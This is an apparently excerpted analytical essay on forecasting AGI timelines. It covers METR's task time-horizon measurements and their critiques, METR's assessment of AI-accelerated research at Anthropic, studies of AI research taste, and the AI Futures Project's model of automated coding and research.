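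Earlier forecasts give less reason to expect a permanent bias toward underestimating progress. The researchers surveyed in 2016 erred equally in both directions. Grace's team could compare 18 milestones with the 2016 survey, and the later rounds gave later dates for 15 of them. The underestimates of 2022 therefore arose partly because forecasts had moved away from earlier, better-balanced ones. If AI progress slowed, forecasters who had learned to expect the pace of 2025 and 2026 would start to overestimate it.

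For tasks with checkable answers, it is reasonable to expect results somewhat sooner than the median forecast of a panel like LEAP, at least while the present trend lasts. It is harder to justify moving the panel's AGI date earlier in the same way. The panel's definition of AGI covers every mainly non-physical occupation, including many whose results are slow to appear or open to dispute, and very few of the forecasts that have come due concern such work. The wave 8 experts gave their median of 2050 four months before the Navier–Stokes proof and six months before the Riemann proof, so some may have already changed their minds.

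## Extrapolating the length of tasks AI can complete

Besides surveying people's expectations, forecasters can measure what AI can do, compare the results with earlier years and extend the trend. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains why ordinary benchmarks are little use for this. Models soon reach nearly full marks, and their scores on the next, harder test can't be compared with scores on the old one.

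METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, instead uses a common scale, the time a human expert needs for a task. An AI's time horizon is the length of task, on that scale, that it completes at a given success rate. At a 50% success rate, the horizon of the best models has grown from two seconds in 2019 to about a working week in November 2026.

### How METR measures a time horizon

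Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) set out the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, picking out the shell script from four file names, takes a person three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and making a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster takes eight hours.

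The team then timed skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, on most of the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, a kind of average that a few very slow people can't distort much. Where nobody had been timed, the researchers estimated the length themselves. Next they ran each AI model about eight times on every task, and a computer scored each run as a success or a failure. Finally they fitted a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to each model's results:

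p = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Fitting finds the h and β that best match the results. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 50%. Because the formula uses logarithms, going from one hour to two counts as the same step as going from ten hours to twenty.

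For a model with a 50% horizon of ten hours and a β of 0.86 (using natural logarithms), the curve gives these chances of success.

| Length of task | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 50 hours | 20% |
| 10 hours | 50% |
| 2 hours | 80% |
| 20 minutes | 95% |
| 3 minutes | 99% |

The 80% horizon is therefore two hours. Its ratio to the 50% horizon is typical, since Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

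A time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an AI can complete, though people often take it to be the time the AI can work unattended. An AI that succeeds at a task usually finishes several times faster than a person would. A 50% success rate on tasks of a given length is an average, and the AI's chance of success can vary widely from task to task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, whose horizon METR first put at 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

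### From two seconds to a working week

Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and early 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the strongest models at the end of that period, had a horizon of about an hour. Part of the improvement came from handling mistakes better. In 12 of the 31 failed runs the team sampled from a late-2023 version of GPT-4, the model kept repeating an action that didn't work. OpenAI's later o1 did this in only 2 of 32 failed runs, though it gave up too early in 16.

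In January 2026, METR (2026) released version 1.1 of its measurements, with 228 tasks. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or longer rose from 14 to 31. On the new set, the horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023, compared with 165 days on the old set.

These tasks also soon became too easy to measure new models reliably. The journalist Timothy Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February. In May, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at about 16 hours and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon* gives the model's 80% horizon as 3 hours 6 minutes, close to what forecasters had expected for the end of the year.

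On 20 November METR published its newest results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adding much longer tasks and some that are more open-ended. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks AI can complete is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

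| Model | Year | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | Not given |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 3 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
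| Claude Mythos Preview | 2026 | About 16 hours | Unreliable above 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | About a working week | Not given |

The figures for models from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5 are METR's from January. In March, METR (2026) described a mistake in its analysis, and correcting it lowered its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

### Extending the line to a working month

If the trend continues, going from today's horizon h to a target H takes log₂(H/h) doublings. METR counts a working month as 167 hours, which is 54 times Mythos Preview's 80% horizon of 3.1 hours, so reaching it takes log₂(54), or about 5.75 doublings. That is 23 months at four months per doubling, which is close to the recent pace, or 40 months at seven months per doubling, the average from 2019 to early 2025. The dates below count from May 2026.

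| 80% horizon | Doublings needed | At four months each | At seven months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| A working week (40 hours) | 3.7 | August 2027 | July 2028 |
| A working month (167 hours) | 5.75 | April 2028 | September 2029 |
| A working year (2,000 hours) | 9.3 | June 2029 | October 2031 |

The 50% horizon needs less growth to reach a month. A month is only about two doublings longer than a week, so the 50% horizon would reach a month in mid-2027 at the latest pace and in early 2028 at the older, slower one. When Kwa and colleagues extended their own trend in 2025, they projected that this would happen between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Progress since then has been fast enough that the horizon would now reach a month before mid-2028 even if the pace slowed to the older rate.

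None of these is a date for AGI. A model with an 80% horizon of a month could do most of the well-specified programming jobs that a competent newcomer would finish in a month. AGI, as the Forecasting Research Institute defines it, must also match strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* looked beyond software to tasks such as driving and operating a computer. It found similar exponential growth, but the horizons themselves were very different. (METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) warns that much of this data is weaker than its data on software.)

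METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. If the horizon in some profession is 1,000 times shorter than in software and grows at the same rate, AI will reach any given horizon length in that profession about ten doublings later than in software. That is a delay of more than three years if each doubling takes four months, and almost six years if each takes seven months.

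The trend is more useful for ruling out early dates. An AI that can't yet manage a month of programming is not AGI on most definitions, so slow progress on software tasks would count against an early arrival. Second Thoughts made this argument about the original results, which many people had read as confirming AGI within five years. Task lengths have doubled faster since then, which has weakened the argument. Progress in software could also bring AGI closer by speeding up AI research, which is why the AI Futures Project uses time horizons to forecast when coding will be automated.

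The growth rate could also change. An AI that reliably notices and repairs its own mistakes could keep working almost indefinitely, so each doubling of task length would come more easily than the last. But growth could also slow, because developers have recently been devoting much more computing power to reinforcement learning and can't keep raising its share of their budgets for ever. METR found that an exponential curve fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that shoots up to infinity. It saw no sign of levelling off, but a curve that later levels off also looks exponential at first.

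### Errors in the horizon and errors in the trend

The confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. The upper bound is 13 times the lower, a gap of 3.7 doublings, or about 15 months of progress if task length doubles every four months. Lee explains that the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so it failed too few to show where its limit lay. METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy". METR had also timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks in version 1.1 that take eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the other 26.

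The trend also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR revised its tasks for version 1.1, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and that of a late-2023 version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, although the models had not changed. The gap between them widened, and the trend became steeper.

Even so, the growth rate is more reliable than any single horizon. If METR picks easy tasks, every model's horizon rises together and the slope hardly changes. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, tested this by allowing for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, while a consistent error in the human times could more than double the horizons or cut them by more than half.

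Estimating task length from successful attempts alone also makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. In the 2025 study, only 286 of the 558 human attempts at the longer tasks succeeded. Accounting for the failures raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%, according to ErnestScribbler. An error of that size changes an extrapolated date by only two or three months. It would be more serious if METR gave the hardest tasks to its best people, because the long tasks would then look too short and the measured growth would be too slow. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

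The statistician William Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a different flaw by dropping the assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes a person. For AI, 30-minute tasks were hardly any harder than 2-minute tasks. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although METR's chart counts both as a tenfold gain. Models crossed that easier range between GPT-4 in 2023 and o1 at the end of 2024, so some of the speed-up in those years may come from the scale rather than from faster progress in AI. This can't account for the growth since then, because outside that range difficulty rises with task length much as METR assumed.

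Another complaint is that a 50% success rate is too low to be useful. After the Mythos result, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus pointed out in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that unreliability is generative AI's main weakness, and that nobody has measured horizons at 95% or 99%. METR answers that measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few faulty tasks could spoil the result. It expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at a similar pace, because the 80% horizon has grown about as fast as the 50% horizon.

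A low success rate matters less when results are easy to check. If a test immediately shows whether a program works, a company can rerun an AI that succeeds half the time until it produces a working program. But half the results the company accepts will be wrong if nobody can tell which ones are good.

### Tidy tasks and ordinary work

Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are too artificial to reveal much about the economy. A computer scores all of them, so they leave little room for judging what a good answer would be. None involves other AI agents, and few limit resources or penalize mistakes. METR acknowledges these differences. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 signs of "messiness", such as novelty or a changing environment, and found that models did worse on messier tasks of the same length. But performance improved about as fast on the messier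 tasks as on the tidier ones. This suggests that messiness delays progress without stopping it, at least over the modest range METR could test.

Internal figures from AI companies now provide a harder test. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete real research tasks on their own.

| Human work needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
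| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The agents' success rate varied widely with the kind of work. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

Fitting METR's formula to these figures, with each group of tasks placed at its midpoint on the logarithmic scale, gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. It doubled every five months, not much slower than on METR's own tasks. The 80% horizon hardly grew, from about 13 minutes to 16. Each month's estimates rest on only two data points, so they are very rough, particularly for the 80% horizon, which is well below the length of the shortest tasks in the data.

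In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that METR's chart greatly overstates what AI can do in real work, and that the gap is widening. The gap is large, since METR's working week is about 18 times as long as 2.2 hours. But METR and OpenAI may be measuring different people's hours. When Kwa and colleagues tested models on METR's own programming jobs, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code, and the models did about as well as expected from the contractors' times. If OpenAI's estimates are based on how long its own researchers would take, a job that METR counts as a week might count as two to eight hours at OpenAI. Much of the gap could therefore arise because insiders finish the same job faster than newcomers.

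That difference matters because employers mostly need work from people who know the business. But it can't explain why reliability on OpenAI's tasks improved so slowly, and Naam's criticism is stronger on that point.

### Work that AI can check for itself

A researcher at Redwood Research estimated in 2026 that the 50% horizon was about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need few new ideas than on METR's tasks. The researcher also considered a gap of well over 100 times plausible. These figures were one person's judgement, and the same researcher had previously expected a gap of only about four times. A factor of 20 equals 4.3 doublings, so if the estimate is right, AI is about 17 months ahead on such tasks at the recent pace.

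The gap exists even though METR's tasks also have automatic scores, because an examiner can often check work that the AI can't easily check while doing it. When an AI can write its own tests, run them and keep correcting its program until it passes, a bad decision only delays it. Redwood Research thinks that losing this ability makes a bigger difference than moving to tasks that even the examiner finds hard to check. Easy checking therefore helps both when developers train the model and when the model does the work.

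The essay describes trying this on two very large software projects, each of which might take a person 3 to 30 years. The AI did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on them with little help, though its code was low quality. On a third project, improving an AI research result that people had already refined, it made only a few days' to a little over a week's progress. It was poor at finding promising ideas and at deciding how long to spend on each, and mostly made small adjustments.

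The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on work that is harder to check. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, using freelance projects that clients had paid for. An agent succeeds only if its result is judged at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at first succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for its new Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for GPT-6 Astra, even though Astra can finish week-long tasks on METR's tests.

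The rise from 2.5% to 41.3% took 13 months, which is evidence against the idea that AI improves quickly only on tasks a computer can grade. But in freelance work, the client has already decided what to order. In its November update, METR also set tasks that leave more of that decision to the AI, including designing new tests of AI that METR's researchers would find useful. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, and that models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

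## Choosing which research to pursue: METR's study of Anthropic

AI that can write code and run experiments still needs somebody to decide which experiments are worth running. Research taste is the skill of making that decision well. Research taste affects when AGI arrives because AI companies increasingly use AI to do AI research, and choosing what to research may be the last part of that work that people still have to do.

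Suppose a research project takes ten weeks, eight for writing code and running tests and two for deciding what to try. If AI does the coding and testing ten times faster, the project takes 2.8 weeks. If AI does them instantly, the project still takes two weeks, so research can't go more than five times faster while people decide at their old pace. Taste also affects how much a team gets from each experiment. A team whose ideas work one time in five finds twice as many improvements, on the same computers, as a team whose ideas work one time in ten.

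### Why research taste is slow to learn

Researchers use taste to decide which problems matter, which ideas might solve them and when to give up. For example, a team that wants its model to make fewer mistakes on long tasks could change the training data, the scoring rule or the design of the network. It can try each change on a small model within days, but some improvements disappear in larger models, and a full-size training run can take months and tie up computers needed for other projects. The team can therefore test only a few changes at full size, and it never learns how the others would have performed.

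By Kahneman and Klein's standard, these are poor conditions for learning. Newsroom America, summarising an MIT Technology Review article, also gives choosing a new research direction as an example of work where reinforcement learning is hard to apply.

Trying many ideas can partly make up for poor research taste. If ten ideas each have a 10% chance of working, there is a 65% chance that at least one does, about the same as for three ideas with a 30% chance each. An Anthropic researcher told METR that colleagues were finding promising directions because they could "spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". Rodriguez quotes the remark in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI). This approach needs clear results from tests that take little time and compute, so it is little help in choosing a training run that takes months.

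AI already carries out experiments well. *When AI builds itself*, an essay published by Anthropic (Favaro and Clark, 2026), reports that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at running a well-specified experiment. It also cites CORE-Bench, which tests whether an AI can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and nearly always fifteen months later. It is harder to tell how much this has sped up research as a whole, because most of the evidence is inside AI companies.

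### Eleven weeks of internal data

METR got access to some of that evidence. It studied Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, figures on computing power and the efficiency of its training methods, staff numbers, internal surveys, and documents about research that AI had done by itself. METR also interviewed about 15 employees.

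METR's main published measurement uses an index that combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. The comparison included three unreleased models stronger than any the public had seen. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training them between July and October 2026.

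In a passage Zvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR writes that the scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This means Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as it used to make in two. Drawing also on evidence it could not publish, METR judges overall that progress on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast as it was between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

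METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, did not cause the acceleration. Its best guess is that Anthropic's use of AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. Taken literally, this means progress without AI's help would be about 1.2 times as fast as before, instead of twice as fast.

Some of the evidence for AI's role is public. Staff described large gains in their own areas, and Rodriguez points out that the acceleration began around when Claude became able to write code by itself for hours. But METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, which weakens the timing as evidence. AI's role has grown since then. Rodriguez reports Anthropic's own estimate that the share of the company's research work Claude did from start to finish, with people supervising, rose from almost none in early 2026 to about a quarter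 by August.

Even so, staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, though there were signs that it would soon contribute more by itself. According to a summary by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, METR thinks AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training alone. A doubled pace is therefore no evidence that AI has research taste, because it could come entirely from people with taste getting their experiments done sooner.

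### How well the doubling holds up

METR repeated its analysis with different statistical methods, benchmarks and sets of models. Rodriguez reports that nearly every version gave around two. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, gives the range as 1.1 to 2.9 and notes that the estimate falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies. METR suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up with its rivals, or that its models were less tuned to the benchmarks than theirs.

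Toby Ord, whose essay on timelines appeared earlier, also arrives at about 1.4, but by different reasoning. Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. For example, if an index that used to rise by 10 points a year has just risen by 19, and five of those points came from a single jump, the underlying pace is 14 points a year, or 1.4 times the old one. METR's finding on training compute counts against this explanation but doesn't rule it out, because compute can grow at a steady average rate and still come in large steps.

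The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that the benchmark scores were only the part of METR's evidence that Anthropic let it publish, and not the main reason for its conclusion. METR has said that the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. The economist Karthik Tadepalli tried to check the result with public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but ended up convinced.

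| Estimate | Pace compared with before October 2025 |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 (plausibly 1.3 to 3) |
| Anthropic's benchmark index, as METR analysed it | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's earlier estimate, without the newest models | 1.7 |
| Ord, allowing for a one-off jump | About 1.4 |
| Analysis including other companies' models | 1.4 |

The choice of baseline also matters. If Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 was unusually slow, as METR thinks possible, an ordinary pace since then would look like an acceleration.

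A more basic limit is that the index measures only tasks that a computer or a language model can grade. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani report METR's warning that the acceleration might not extend to "messy" tasks, which are harder to define. The index could also miss real progress. METR points out that AI's scores on mathematics benchmarks have not started rising much faster, although AI has begun to solve Millennium problems. METR also writes that growth in the index has sometimes understated growth in models' real-world effects.

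### The redactions and Anthropic's response

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report. METR wrote about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure. METR could disclose only that evidence had been redacted and which of its conclusions depended on it. METR accepts that the public must rely on its judgement far more than is ideal, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

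McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing what was driving the acceleration would hurt Anthropic commercially and help other companies speed up, worsening the risks that METR worries about. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, though it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He also promised Anthropic's own analysis within weeks.

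Outsiders can have some confidence that progress at Anthropic has sped up, since the published scores show it under most methods and the company agrees. They have little basis for accepting the 80% figure except trust in METR. Even so, several forecasters moved their predicted dates for AGI earlier because of the study.

Anthropic has since changed its position on one important point. Its safety policy sets a threshold at which AI-assisted research doubles the pace of progress. In August the company reported an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's private data, so the statement was only just true. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models of 15 July had already crossed its early warning threshold.

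On 9 November Anthropic wrote that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. The next day, in a filing for its stock market listing, the company said that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) that both statements can be true, because the first is about a single model and the second about where the company expects its research to go.

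On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks. It will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic can verify either step. Amodei wrote that AI could not yet build its own successor but might be able to soon.

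### Why staff reports of twelvefold gains are weak evidence

Anthropic's employees report much larger gains than METR measured. In informal Slack polls and interviews, users of the company's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR considers these answers very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), because people gave them with little thought and because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster to the same degree.

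METR had already shown how wrong such impressions can be. In the first half of 2025 it ran a trial with 16 experienced developers who worked on open-source projects they knew well. They listed 246 real tasks, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. Random assignment should have made the two sets of tasks about equally hard, so any consistent difference in time came from the AI. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, though they believed afterwards that it had made them 20% faster.

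On a job that would take an hour without AI, the developers took about 71 minutes with AI and believed they had taken 48. They overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. Correcting for an error of that size would reduce a twelvefold gain only to eightfold, so it can't explain the whole gap between 12 and 2.

Much of the rest probably comes from the difference between a person's work and a company's progress. An employee who has Claude run ten extra analyses may feel ten times as productive, even if the extra ones are worth little. All the employees also share a limited supply of computers for their experiments. A simple formula from economics shows how much this could matter:

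progress = labour^0.3 × compute^0.7

If compute stays the same and labour becomes 12 times as productive, progress becomes about 2.1 times as fast (12^0.3). The exponent of 0.3 is only illustrative, but it shows how individuals could truly become 12 times as productive while the company's progress only doubles in speed.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with more developers and newer tools, but the results were unreliable. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain why in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. More developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have changed who volunteered, and it could not measure time properly for people who ran several AI agents at once. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not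 want to do them without AI. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks where AI would have helped most, so METR thinks its estimate of how much AI helps is probably too low.

The slowdown of early 2025 therefore doesn't show how AI affects programming today, but it is still good evidence that people misjudge that effect. METR has applied this lesson to people's estimates whether they are high or low. In February 2026 Anthropic used a staff survey to help argue that the risk from AI automating research was very low. METR (2026) replied that the survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, its framing and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as negative.

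Counts of code have similar problems. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

### Testing research judgement directly

None of this tests whether AI can choose research well. One test is to describe two ideas whose results are known and ask a model which worked better. For *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of competing ideas from conference papers, such as two methods for getting round a model's safety training, along with their benchmark results. They trained a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on about 6,000 pairs, gave it a tool for finding related papers, and tested it on 1,585 pairs published after GPT-4.1's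 training data ended.

| Who predicted | Which ideas | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | Language-processing research | 48.9% |
| Trained system | Language-processing research | 64.4% |
| Trained system | All test pairs | 77% |
| Trained system | Unpublished ideas | 63.6% |

The 25 experts did no better than chance, since guessing would get half of the comparisons right. Neither did OpenAI's o3, then one of the strongest models available, when the team used it without special training. The trained model's advantage came from learning from thousands of finished comparisons. A human researcher may finish only a few dozen projects in a career. The simple formulas that outperformed clinicians also depended on many past cases.

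However, most of the pairs came from published papers, and researchers seldom publish ideas that fail completely, so the lower score on unpublished ideas is probably a better guide to how useful such a system would be in a laboratory. Each question also supplied both ideas and the measure of success, which leaves out much of what taste involves.

Thinking of good ideas is a separate skill, and a convincing proposal may turn out badly. For *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang randomly assigned 43 researchers ideas to carry out, some written by experts and some by AI. Each researcher spent more than 100 hours on the work, and other experts then reviewed the results without knowing where the ideas came from. Before the ideas were tried, reviewers had rated the AI's as more novel than the experts'. Afterwards, the AI ideas' scores for novelty, excitement and effectiveness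 fell significantly more than those of the human ideas, and on many measures they ended up lower. People's ratings of proposals are therefore a poor test of an AI's taste, and training an AI on them could teach it to write proposals that only sound promising.

The models used in both experiments are now far out of date. METR's November tests used recent models, and its staff still judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Designing an evaluation means deciding what is worth measuring, with no list of options and no score to aim for, so it is closer to a research leader's work than choosing between two finished proposals is. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the move towards more creative tests and told MIT Technology Review that the models' weakness on open-ended tasks did not surprise him.

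## The AI Futures Project's model of automated research

If AI could choose research as well as a company's best scientists, the company could leave all its research to AI, and each new model would help build the next. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) estimates when this will happen and divides the process into three stages: AI first takes over coding, then the choice of what to research ("research taste"), and then improves itself without human researchers.

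Anyone can change the model's settings on the group's website. The authors say that data support only some of the settings and that the rest are intuitive guesses. They also adjust the results by hand before publishing a forecast.

### From coding to self-improvement

The first stage ends with the Automated Coder (AC), an AI good enough at coding that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The calculation uses a more exact test. With no more than 5% of the computing power of today's company, an AC working alone must do as much coding as the company's human coders would without AI.

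The date depends mainly on effective compute, which combines the computing power used for training with the efficiency of the software. If better methods let a company train an equally good model with half the computing power, its effective compute doubles without any new chips. The AI Futures Project estimates how much effective compute an AC needs, then projects when the leading company will have it. It expects slower future growth in the company's supply of chips and researchers to delay that date, and AI's growing help with research to bring it forward.

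The second stage ends with the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), which can do all the coding and has the research taste of the company's best human researcher. This stage is short if AI already has good research taste when the AC arrives, or if its taste improves quickly. Automated coding also shortens the stage, but only to a limited extent, because experiments still take computer time to run, however quickly the code is written.

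In the third stage, better AI finds improvements faster, but the easy improvements run out. The authors compare these two effects with a ratio, b, which is the time each doubling of research speed takes divided by the time the previous doubling took. If taste is the only thing improving, then

b = 2^(d/q − 1)

where d is how quickly new ideas get harder to find and q is how quickly AI's taste improves. In December 2025 the median settings were 0.315 for d and 0.248 for q, which makes b about 1.2. The table shows how much this ratio matters if the first doubling takes six months. Five doublings make research 32 times as fast.

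| b | Each doubling takes | Time for five doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 20% longer than the last | 45 months |
| 1.0 | As long as the last | 30 months |
| 0.7 | 30% less time than the last | 17 months |

The AI Futures Project ran the model many times with different settings. In 38% of the runs, b was below 1, so better taste alone kept research accelerating, and in 17% it was below 0.7. More computing power and better coding also help, so progress can be fast even when b is above 1.

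The model also estimates when Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) will arrive, which here must be able to automate 95% of the jobs that Americans do remotely. The AI Futures Project calls its extrapolation from skill at AI research to skill at everything else "very rough". The extrapolation is a large one, because an AI that has learned from millions of quick experiments on other AIs has had no comparable practice at running a company or settling a lawsuit.

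### Three ways to date the Automated Coder

The AI Futures Project first estimated when an AC would arrive using only METR's time horizons. It chose the 80% horizon an AC would need and extended the trend to that length. If the horizon keeps doubling every four months, it will reach one working year in June 2029. Requiring three years instead of one adds about six months, and requiring a hundred years adds 27 months. In December, Kokotajlo was unsure whether a horizon of one month would be enough or an AC would need a hundred years.

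The shape of the curve can matter even more. The authors expect AI to eventually beat people at tasks of any length. Its horizon would then be infinite, so they think the doublings must get faster. With Kokotajlo's December settings, the accelerating curve gave an AC in 2029. A steady exponential gave 2034, or 2030 with the faster doubling time of recent years, about four months.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two other methods in August. Their favourite uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so they extrapolate uplift minus one, which measures only the gain from AI. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the gain was doubling every five months, and that an AC would correspond to an uplift of 20. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19:

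log₂(19 / 1) ≈ 4.25 doublings, and 4.25 × 5 ≈ 21 months

Counting from August 2026, the AC arrives in May 2028. Changing one estimate at a time shows which ones matter.

| Estimate changed | AC arrives |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Uplift is already 4, the average in Anthropic's April staff survey | September 2027 |
| Uplift is only 1.2, the top of the range in METR's second trial | May 2029 |
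| The gain doubles every 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| An AC needs an uplift of 32 | September 2028 |

The forecast depends little on the required uplift, which is the method's main advantage over time horizons. But the estimate of today's uplift can shift the forecast by 20 months, and nobody has measured that uplift well. METR thinks its own trial result was too low, and estimates from staff surveys are probably too high.

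The doubling time also comes largely from surveys. Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of 1.25 at first and 4 seven months later, so the gain (uplift minus 1) doubled about every two months. The authors lengthened this to 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview was further ahead than Anthropic's long-term trend suggested, and Kokotajlo chose five months partly out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower. They argue that exaggeration does not affect the growth rate unless it is getting worse. This is true only if staff always exaggerate the gain by the same factor. Small errors also matter a lot when uplift is close to 1. If the first figure had really been 1.5, the gain would have doubled 2.6 times in those seven months instead of 3.6.

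The other new method extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. Revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and the leading models have been gaining about 15 points a year. The authors expect revenue growth to slow and use a current rate of five- to sevenfold a year. At sixfold annual growth, a company with annual revenue of $50 billion would reach $1 trillion in 20 months and $5 trillion in 31, so the date depends on how much revenue the forecaster expects an AC to generate. Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on prices and on how much computing power a company gives its customers instead of its researchers.

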